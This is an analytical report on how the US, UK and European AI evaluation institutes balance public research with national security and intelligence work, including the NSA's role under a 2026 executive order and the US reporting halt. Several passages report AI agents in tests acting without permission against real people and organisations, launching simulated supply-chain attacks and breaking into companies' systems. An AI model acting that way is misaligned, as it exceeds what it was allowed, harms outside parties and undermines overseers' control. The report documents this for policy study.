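The NSA director then makes "such a determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST isn't on this shorter list, so it has a say in designing the test but no guaranteed say in which models are covered. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or does both. Horizon reads it as the power to designate a model, which fits the next clause, where developers may ask the government whether their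 model qualifies.

The NSA is well qualified for this job because it has some of the government's best cyber specialists, who know more than almost anyone about how real attacks work. But its director also commands US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace, so the person who decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered also leads forces that might want to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the assessments as covering both defensive and offensive cyber uses of AI, although the order refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities".

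Clause (b) sets up a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and they can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

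The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone else in October, the government's window would open on 2 August at the earliest. Officials would see the model before the banks did and could influence which banks received it.

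The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and "use". The order doesn't define "use", which is the most important word in the clause for redirection. A strict use requirement could limit the NSA to testing a model. A loose one might also let the agency try the model on its own intelligence problems during the same 30 days. Developers and the government have to settle this in the framework or in separate terms.

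Clause (c) prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or approval before release. It doesn't remove the government's powers under other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict Anthropic's models.

Section 3 deals only with cyber capabilities. The new process doesn't include the institute's tests of biological and chemical knowledge, or research on whether people can keep control of an AI system. This could protect the institute, because no other agency has a presidential order to take over these subjects. It could also mean that these subjects get less attention and money.

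CSIS doubts that the order will change much for companies, since five large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks. It mattered more inside the government, where some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Both views can be right, because a developer may go through much the same tests as before, with an intelligence agency now deciding their purpose.

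Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, a related memorandum on the use of AI in national security. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and requires that the systems the agencies adopt be reliable, controllable and lawful. Horizon points out that the memorandum gives the Commerce Department no role, while the NSA's AI Security Center is to run joint exercises with companies, attacking their systems to find weaknesses.

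The AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and reportedly supplies experts to an NSA and Cyber Command project on running commercial models on the most highly classified government systems. No public evidence shows that CAISI's results are used in that project. But the Center's staff know what the tests found and also help the military adopt the models, so they could use the results in that work without anyone sending a formal request.

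### After the 60-day deadline

The deadline fell on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability that developers may decline.

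The White House disclosed little else about the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework wasn't classified, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

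It makes sense to keep the benchmarks secret, since models can learn the answers to published tests and an attacker could learn which skills the government considers most dangerous. Keeping the threshold secret is easier to question, though a developer who knew the exact line might stop just short of it. The government had evidently shown a draft of the unclassified framework to three of the companies it would apply to, so it could hardly have considered every part of it too dangerous to release. Publishing the rules on use would have shown whether the NSA may do anything with a model besides test it.

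Because the text is secret, it is also hard to tell what CAISI's role is. The order makes NIST only a consultant, but Transformer wrote in July that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and Reuters reported in October that it had a role in the framework. CISA, which the order made a joint leader, may have a smaller role than the order gave it. It had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had no confirmed director. By November the White House appeared to be sidelining it in an important AI security project, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. The order's list of leaders and consultants is therefore a poor guide to who does the work. If CISA has dropped out, the NSA has lost the civilian cyber agency that was supposed to lead with it.

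The Congressional Research Service identified weaknesses that would remain even if the framework worked as planned. Large developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

### Secrecy: the halt to public reports

The institute has lost independence in three ways since 2025, and they call for different remedies. Secrecy keeps finished research from the public. Political control lets officials decide who leads the institute, what it does or what it may release. Lack of money limits how much it can do without help. These can be separated by asking whether an event would still have happened without one of them.

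The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing its results within the government.

Gizmodo, citing the newspaper's unnamed sources, reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people might misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House didn't give this explanation on the record. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

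Concern about misuse could justify withholding some reports, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do the same. But that concern doesn't explain a pause on all the reports, because officials could have reviewed each one and removed the dangerous parts. Britain's institute had already published a summary of what Mythos could do in a simulated attack, so by June there was little reason to keep scores of that kind secret. The case for secrecy is weakest for models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test.

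Even before the halt, the institute hadn't published most of its work. In May NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but that total includes evaluations that were never made public. Under the agreements, developers receive their results in confidence, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing. Confidentiality was a condition of access from the beginning. The halt affected the smaller part of the work that the institute had been free to publish.

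Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios in the White House and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes the institute. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he wasn't asking for a less military institute. He argued that published tests help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn developers away from unsafe Chinese models. Because Budd supports the administration's aims, his argument shows that the halt had drawbacks even for someone who cares mainly about competition with China.

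Budd's letter describes the NSA as having somewhat more power than the order gives it. He writes that the agency's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's sentence about the director's determination follows a passage on both the threshold and the sharing, but it most naturally refers to the threshold and the designation of models. If Budd's interpretation prevailed, the head of an intelligence agency would control the release of the cyber assessments as well as the choice of models.

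Congress asked more questions in August, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News ran on 8 November. By then the framework had been complete for three months, but the institute was still not publishing. Officials could answer that they were still carrying out the order, since it has no end date. That answer would be hard to check, because the pause is tied to a process that nobody outside the government can observe.

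The halt doesn't seem to cover everything that involves the institute. In October, Scale AI released scores from DualChem, a chemistry test it had built with the institute. But these were the company's own results, and they don't replace the institute's judgement of what a particular model can do.

Secrecy explains why results stayed inside the government, but the halt in publication is also evidence of political control. White House officials made the decision, and there is no sign that the institute's researchers thought their reports were too dangerous to publish. Money had little to do with it, because the institute continued its tests, and a finished report costs far less to publish than to produce.

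### Political control: leaders and reporting lines

White House officials may have helped run the institute even before the halt. Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him around April 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a report by the news site The Information, which relied on a senior Commerce official. If the account is right, Cairncross already had the commerce secretary's invitation to help run the institute when he told it to stop publishing, so the secretary was poorly placed to protect it from the White House.

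Also in April, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The administration had declared Anthropic a risk to the government's supply chain after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A dispute over military use may therefore have helped decide who could lead a civilian testing body. Burns's removal is the clearest case of political control, because neither secrecy nor a small budget could have caused it.

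Chris Fall's resignation three months after he took over is weaker evidence, because people leave government jobs for many reasons. But the two changes together left the institute without a permanent head while other agencies were dividing up the work in its field.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. But according to Transformer, the people with influence included the president's former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

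This is a lack of influence, which is different from a lack of research independence. An institute could choose its own studies, publish whatever it found and still be ignored. Elected leaders and their appointees are entitled to decide whether to restrict a product, and they may have reasons that no technical test can settle. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was continuing its testing and research as before. Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed one of its findings.

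In October the president gave part of the institute's job to a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, set up to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and Wiles, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the named leaders is from the Commerce Department.

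Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump's announcement, which makes the force responsible for coordinating the government's contact with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Five months earlier, NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary contact for testing and research on commercial AI. The two roles can coexist if the force handles policy and leaves testing to CAISI. But a company that wants to influence the government now has good reason to call Clayton or Wiles first.

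The trade and personnel agencies have seats on the force, so it isn't simply an intelligence body. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration now treats model safety as a national security matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His concern about secrecy is plausible given what happened to the framework, although the force was only a month old and had little record to judge.

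The Information's report, which Reuters relayed on 12 October, mainly described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the president's staff make decisions about AI. Nobody disclosed the officials' names.

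The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two anonymous former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story doesn't name. This may be how the October plan works in practice, or a substitute for it. The two reports are more credible together because they used different sources and agree about the direction of the change. Still, no public document sets out the arrangement, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

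Moving the institute by informal request is itself a problem, because it leaves lawmakers no written order that would show whether White House staff may choose the institute's studies or edit its reports. On paper, the institute remains part of a civilian measurement agency.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The second group has a point, because the institute tested one of Anthropic's models in time to inform the decision but apparently didn't change it. If its leaders had worked near Wiles, she might have listened to them, but she could also have told them what she hoped to hear. Because the institute has stopped publishing, outsiders would have no report to compare with the decision, and so no good way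 to tell which had happened.

### Money: dependence on other agencies

The shortage of money began before the Trump administration. According to Axios, NIST was short of cash in April 2024, when Christiano joined, and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's AI order. The institute's own regular budget has since stayed at $10 million a year. Executive Order 14409 relies on money that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the new benchmarks.

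The institute's small budget affects it slowly, in ways that are hard to connect to a single event. The budget didn't cause Burns's removal or stop the reports. But with about 30 people, the institute has to borrow expertise in nuclear weapons, secure laboratories and perhaps evaluators from the agencies in TRAINS. A lending agency can influence which tests come first without giving any instruction, by having staff available for one subject and not for another. No public record shows this happening, but the institute has too little money to refuse much help.

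The staff losses that the Associated Press reported in November probably make the dependence worse, though it isn't known how many people left over money and how many over politics. Outside demand for a stronger institute hasn't solved the problem. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. According to Horizon, the company also argued that evaluations should remain with a civilian agency. A developer has its own reasons to prefer a small technical office to the NSA, but anyone who wants the results to be public shares that interest.

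Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and they could increase the institute's budget. That would let it hire more of its own specialists and borrow fewer from the security agencies. More money wouldn't restore the public reports, because the institute already had the money to write them when the White House told it to stop.

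## How does the UK institute combine public research with security work?

The British institute publishes more about new models than its American counterpart, even though an official from the intelligence agency GCHQ ran it for most of the year before August 2026. Since the government renamed it in February 2025, its ties to security agencies have grown closer and its public research has become broader. Its work with the defence ministry is the hardest part for outsiders to judge.

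### What the renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". The timing suggests that the new name was partly a signal to Washington. That would fit Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change", since the government could send that signal by changing only the name.

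But Kyle also made practical changes. He created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. He told Parliament that the institute would share its research with Britain's allies. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, so a minister could evidently add to its programme just by telling it to.

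The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, was apparently not new. Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists were already collaborating closely with the laboratory, and promised that they would continue to work with partners across government. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community". The government was making this relationship more prominent and probably expanding it.

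The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle described this in two ways on the same day. He told Onwurah that it "will not focus on" those issues, which sounds like a new limit. In his statement to Parliament, he said the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. By that account, the institute had never concentrated on those subjects, so the government was dropping nothing.

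### Had the focus been on security from the start?

Hogarth agreed with the second account. "The institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in a statement that Mark Say quoted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The institute's earlier publications partly support him. Its first technical blog post, in May 2024, reported tests of leading models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. None of the posts from the year before the renaming in the AI Security Institute's list of its work was mainly about bias or discrimination.

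But the same list contains work that few people would call security research. In September 2024 the institute published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. The next month it offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on society and its institutions. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the exclusion of bias a significant departure from the institute's November 2023 mandate.

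Hogarth was therefore right about the institute's main priority but made its early work sound narrower than it was. Even if he was right about the work, the critics still had grounds for complaint, because the government had given up a commitment as well as a research subject. While bias was in its mandate, the institute could start testing for it if the evidence got worse, but after February 2025 its staff would have had to explain why they were doing so.

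### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, made this complaint on the day of the announcement. He accepted that dealing with national security risks is an essential duty of government, and he praised the plan to act on crime. But he objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias, and that it was unclear who would now deal with harms it had earlier promised to tackle through its own institute. He also mentioned AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported his criticism nationally.

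Kyle's statement to Parliament ten days later was the closest thing to a reply, although he didn't name his critics. He said that his department dealt with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and a separate programme on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. This answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but it doesn't replace what the institute could have offered, because neither programme, as Kyle described it, had a large technical team with access to models before release.

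Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, worried instead that military systems would pass superficial tests before they were ready. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence. She argued that these models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and that an adversary may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate such risks.

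Khlaaf also wanted the testing to be "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle didn't answer this point, and in his statement he instead described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading developers. As her argument shows, a civilian institute can do harm by being too lenient with a military project, as well as by helping it too much. But the work Kyle described in his letter is narrower than what she feared. He wrote about assessing what models can do in science and did not mention approving systems for the armed forces.

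### The links to security agencies today

Kyle's letter described the purpose of the defence work only as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI". This probably means testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The defence laboratory has expertise in this subject that few civilian bodies could match. Kyle did not explain who chooses the questions, who pays for the work, or whether the laboratory may use the results for anything other than protection. Those details would show whether the institute is using the military's expertise for its own work or doing work for the military.

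Of the institute's three security links, the military one is the least visible in its publications, perhaps because so much of that work involves weapons. In its list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026, no title or summary mentions the defence laboratory, while two mention GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. One of those posts, from September 2025, is about how researchers should report weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and the other, from spring 2026, is about how defenders can use advanced AI. The crime work has also produced public results, including a method for measuring how much a model helps with fraud and cybercrime.

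The appointment of Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as interim director in September 2025 brought the institute closer to the intelligence agencies. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed the appointment, which the institute then confirmed, and predicted that it would strengthen the institute's partnerships with those agencies. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, Beaumont had worked on understanding AI threats and speeding up the responsible adoption of AI. He would have known how a security agency could use a good evaluation, but that doesn't by itself show that he steered the research towards GCHQ's needs. The institute published some of its best-known work under him, including its tests of Mythos.

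Beaumont no longer runs the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that he was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, was taking over as director. Nate Burnikell, who had led the institute's research and evaluation teams according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*, became chief strategy officer. Both men were using the title of director by 30 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

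The institute therefore has a permanent head again, one who doesn't come from an intelligence agency. But when Beaumont returned to GCHQ, he took with him detailed knowledge of the institute's methods, its staff and presumably its unpublished results. GCHQ would otherwise have had to ask for much of this. Such moves are common in the civil service and there is nothing improper about this one, but it does mean that knowledge can pass from a civilian institute to an intelligence service without anyone deciding to share it.

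The institute's division of leadership may offer some protection. Its June 2026 advertisement for Beaumont's job, *Director AISI*, described the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders of about 200 staff. The director leads on policy, operations and national security, including relations with the security agencies, while the chief research officer leads on scientific direction. A request from GCHQ would normally go to the director, and the chief research officer would have a strong say in whether it was worth the scientists' time. But they share responsibility for strategy, so the arrangement depends a good deal on who holds the jobs.

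Security agencies can also influence the research without requesting anything. The AI Security Institute says it concentrates on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, and its list of subjects may change as it gathers views from across government and society. An intelligence service could use this process to change the institute's priorities by persuading it that a threat was growing. A health ministry could do the same, though it might find it harder to present its concerns as threats to national security.

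### Did the public research become narrower?

As a rough test, the table counts the posts in the institute's online list by main subject for the years beginning 14 February 2024 and 14 February 2025. Each post counts once, under the subject its title and summary suggest. The institute's own labels are too broad to use here, because it filed 15 of the first year's 23 posts under "Organisation", including those about its tests of new models. Twelve posts have no date in the list, but their position shows which year they belong to.

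| Main subject | Year before renaming | Year after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, crime, and attacks on models or their safeguards | 2 | 7 |
| Model behaviour and human control | 1 | 7 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 5 |
| General capabilities, testing methods and tools | 11 | 7 |
| Plans, partnerships, overviews and news | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

Posts on misuse and crime rose from 9% of the total to 21%, as expected after the renaming. But posts on whether models behave as intended and stay under human control grew even faster, from one to seven. Posts about people and society also increased. They included three studies that are not security research in the narrow sense: a large experiment on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, a study of how voters use chatbots for political information, and a pilot study of whether AI makes office workers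 more productive.

The institute's research agenda of May 2025 covered cyber-attacks, human control of AI, disruption to society and the influence of AI on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority. The institute also funds work by others. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund from the institute and its partners for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Armies also want AI systems that follow instructions, so this research has military as well as civilian uses. But the projects are spread across teams outside the institute, which makes them an unlikely way to meet a particular agency's needs.

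Some of the subjects Birtwistle listed are still missing from the institute's posts. The productivity study is relevant to jobs, but no post in either year was mainly about bias, inequality or the environment. The institute has kept to Kyle's statement that it would not focus on bias.

The count has several weaknesses. Some posts could go in a different row. For example, a joint international exercise on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information counts as general testing because its main purpose was to improve methods. Each post also counts once, though posts vary greatly in size. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), about an academic conference, introduces ten papers. The list omits a May 2024 announcement of a San Francisco office, which would have gone in the last row, and some research papers. One of these is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a June preprint in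 which Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford compared how well AI systems, debate champions and professional canvassers persuade people.

The institute's growth makes the numbers harder to interpret. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff two years later. With three times as many people, it could take on more security work and still publish more on other subjects. Security work may therefore have slowed the growth of those subjects without this being visible in the count. A budget cut that forced the institute to choose between security work and other subjects would be a clearer test.

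There are signs that the institute later shifted towards cyber work. None of the 33 posts in the year after the renaming was mainly about how well models can hack. Between 17 February and 26 October 2026, at least eight of 39 were about that or about how defenders could use the same skills. Some of these appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos, so alarm over that model can't fully explain the change. Models were getting much better at hacking, and a purely civilian institute would have had good reason to study this too. In the same months, the institute published work on whether chatbots flatter their users and whether they admit to being AI when someone asks.

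The most serious limitation of the table is that it includes only published work. It would look the same whether the institute had written fifty confidential reports for intelligence agencies or none.

### Why it still publishes on new models

The immediate reason is that the American institute was ordered to stop and, as far as the public knows, the British one was not. After its spring reports on Mythos and GPT-5.5, the British institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks reach victims through software they already trust.

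Such reports were rarer just after the renaming. In the following year, only one post was mainly about tests of named new models, compared with two the year before. It covered a November 2025 study of whether three of Anthropic's models misbehave. The institute's reputation for quick public reports on individual models therefore rests largely on its reports since April 2026, when Mythos made the subject urgent.

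In July 2026, a month into the American halt, the British institute published the two bodies' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. The halt evidently had an exception for this study, and the White House would have liked the result. It is much less certain that a joint report on an American model could have been published.

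The British institute has also published findings that embarrassed it. During a routine cyber test, its AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident and later published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. An institute protecting its standing with ministers or developers could have tried to conceal the incident, so the disclosure is better evidence of openness than a favourable report would be.

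Openness is easier for the British institute than for its American counterpart, which belongs to a department that promotes American AI. A damaging report on an American model does little harm to British industry. Publishing also gives Britain influence that it couldn't get from the size of its own AI companies. The institute said in its advertisement for a director that its next phase was about turning technical ability into "lasting international influence". In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute can act as an honest broker on technical questions because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower.

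The AI Security Institute's larger budget also helps, because it pays for specialists whom the American institute might have to borrow. The institute says it has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. With these resources, it can run large tests without depending on a defence ministry's staff or machines. But money can't be the whole explanation, because a lack of it didn't cause the American halt.

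Political backing has probably mattered more. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has made human control of AI a main theme of Britain's coming G20 presidency. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about the institute's letter to him. The institute wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although it remained "highly uncertain" about this. It also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

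Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Trump, by contrast, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press noted in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The letter was mainly about losing control of AI, so the institute's work on that subject still reaches the top of government. But the prime minister asked for this warning to be public because it supported his policy, and the institute has not yet faced the harder decision of whether to publish something a prime minister would rather hide.

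The institute is also more exposed to the prime minister's wishes than it used to be. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the technology department that had housed it and moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The move resembles the American plan to bring the US institute's leaders closer to the White House. The results have been very different so far, but more because the prime minister and the president want different things than because any rule protects the British researchers.

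The institute relies on the consent of foreign developers, which also exposes it to pressure from the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's report, so the restriction didn't stop it from releasing results it already had. A longer restriction would have left it with little new to publish about American models, regardless of what British ministers wanted.

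## Where do other countries draw the line?

The British and American institutes depend largely on political goodwill for their independence. The European Union relies more on law, because its AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems. Canada has put its institute in a civilian ministry, while France has given security officials joint charge of its institute. Germany's institute opened only in August 2026 and doesn't yet have a permanent legal form.

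### The European Union: a line drawn by purpose

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the AI Act to the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has enforcement powers, so it depends less on developers' consent than the British and American institutes do.

Article 2(3) of the Act limits those powers. It does not affect member states' authority over national security, whatever kind of body does the work. It also excludes AI systems that companies or governments sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

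The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, whoever owns it. A private contractor's targeting software is outside the Act, but a defence ministry that used AI to sort applications for ordinary office jobs might well be covered, because hiring office staff is not a military purpose. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so an army can use an unmodified commercial product and still be exempt if it uses the product only for military work.

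A general-purpose model usually has both civilian and military users. Suppose a developer sells one model to hospitals and to a defence ministry, which builds a targeting tool on it. The EU AI Act covers the hospitals' tools but not the ministry's. On the most natural reading, the developer still has duties to the AI Office for the model itself, because a model with civilian users isn't exclusively military. A version trained for the ministry alone would probably be exempt, so the AI Office might never see it, even if it knew the public model well.

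The exclusion in Article 2(3) keeps the AI Office from supervising military AI, and no defence ministry can use the Act to make the Office approve a weapon. But the article only settles which systems the Act covers and doesn't limit who may use the Office's findings. If the Office found that a model was very good at hacking, only other rules, such as those on confidentiality, could keep the result from an intelligence service.

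Recital 24 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state and that defence policy has a special character. The aim was evidently to keep the EU out of national governments' security work, and any protection this gives civilian evaluators is a side effect.

The line may also be hard to find in practice. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, argues that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the exclusion doesn't mention. The police and an intelligence service might use the same software to look for the same bomb plot. Negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stages of their talks, and a future court ruling could still change its scope.

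### France: security officials help to steer

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a centre of technical expertise for digital regulation. According to LNE (2025), the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA together with the Directorate General for Enterprise, an economic department.

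The organisation chart in the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* places ANSSI inside the secretariat. The SGDSN therefore controls one of INESIA's four members as well as helping to lead it. The chart also shows units for non-proliferation, arms exports and the protection of secrets. A finding about a model's knowledge of weapons would be useful to at least two of these units.

The secretariat also prepares the president's defence councils. In October 2026 Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole council to AI, and the armed forces minister and the chief of the defence staff were due to attend, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. Because the secretariat helps to steer the evaluators, it could include their results in the papers for such a meeting without a formal request. No public document shows that it has done so. The SGDSN is a coordinating office,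 not an army or a spy service, and it shares the lead with the economic department.

France has published some AI security work that involved the military. In February 2025 ANSSI published a risk analysis on attacks against AI systems. ANSSI lists the defence ministry's AI agency among the co-signatories, along with the data protection authority, Inria, LNE, PEReN and 19 international partners. But a general analysis is much easier to publish than a test of a particular model, so its publication is weak evidence of how INESIA would handle a sensitive result.

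Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, has given a non-military reason for secrecy. He argued in November 2026 that France needs its own proprietary test sets because they give developers a reason to talk to French evaluators (Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*). He also wanted closer relations with developers, who may refuse to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A test set provides less leverage once it is public, so INESIA could have grounds to withhold its best work even if the SGDSN were not involved.

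INESIA's legal status is unclear. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) called it a "future" institute in July, more than a year after its launch. But INESIA published guidance for other evaluators that summer, and Sportisse described Inria's role in the institute in November. INESIA was clearly operating in late 2026, though the government may have been planning to give it a new legal form.

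### Germany: a security decision with civilian hosts

Germany formally decided to create its institute on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, made the decision. The institute's goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. An industry group told The Decoder that the institute was based on Britain's.

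Two existing agencies form the core of Germany's AI safety institute for now. Neither is a military or intelligence body, and both are less military than the institute's founder. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles "security", which means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, handles "safety", which concerns unintended errors. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the example of a medical AI that misses a tumour. The interior and digital ministries announced the institute's opening together.

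One weakness of this division of labour is that either agency could claim an incident that is both an unintended error and a cyber-attack. The recent cases mentioned by dpa-AFX, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' systems during tests, are examples. If the BSI usually took such cases, research on how to control AI systems might slowly become cybersecurity research.

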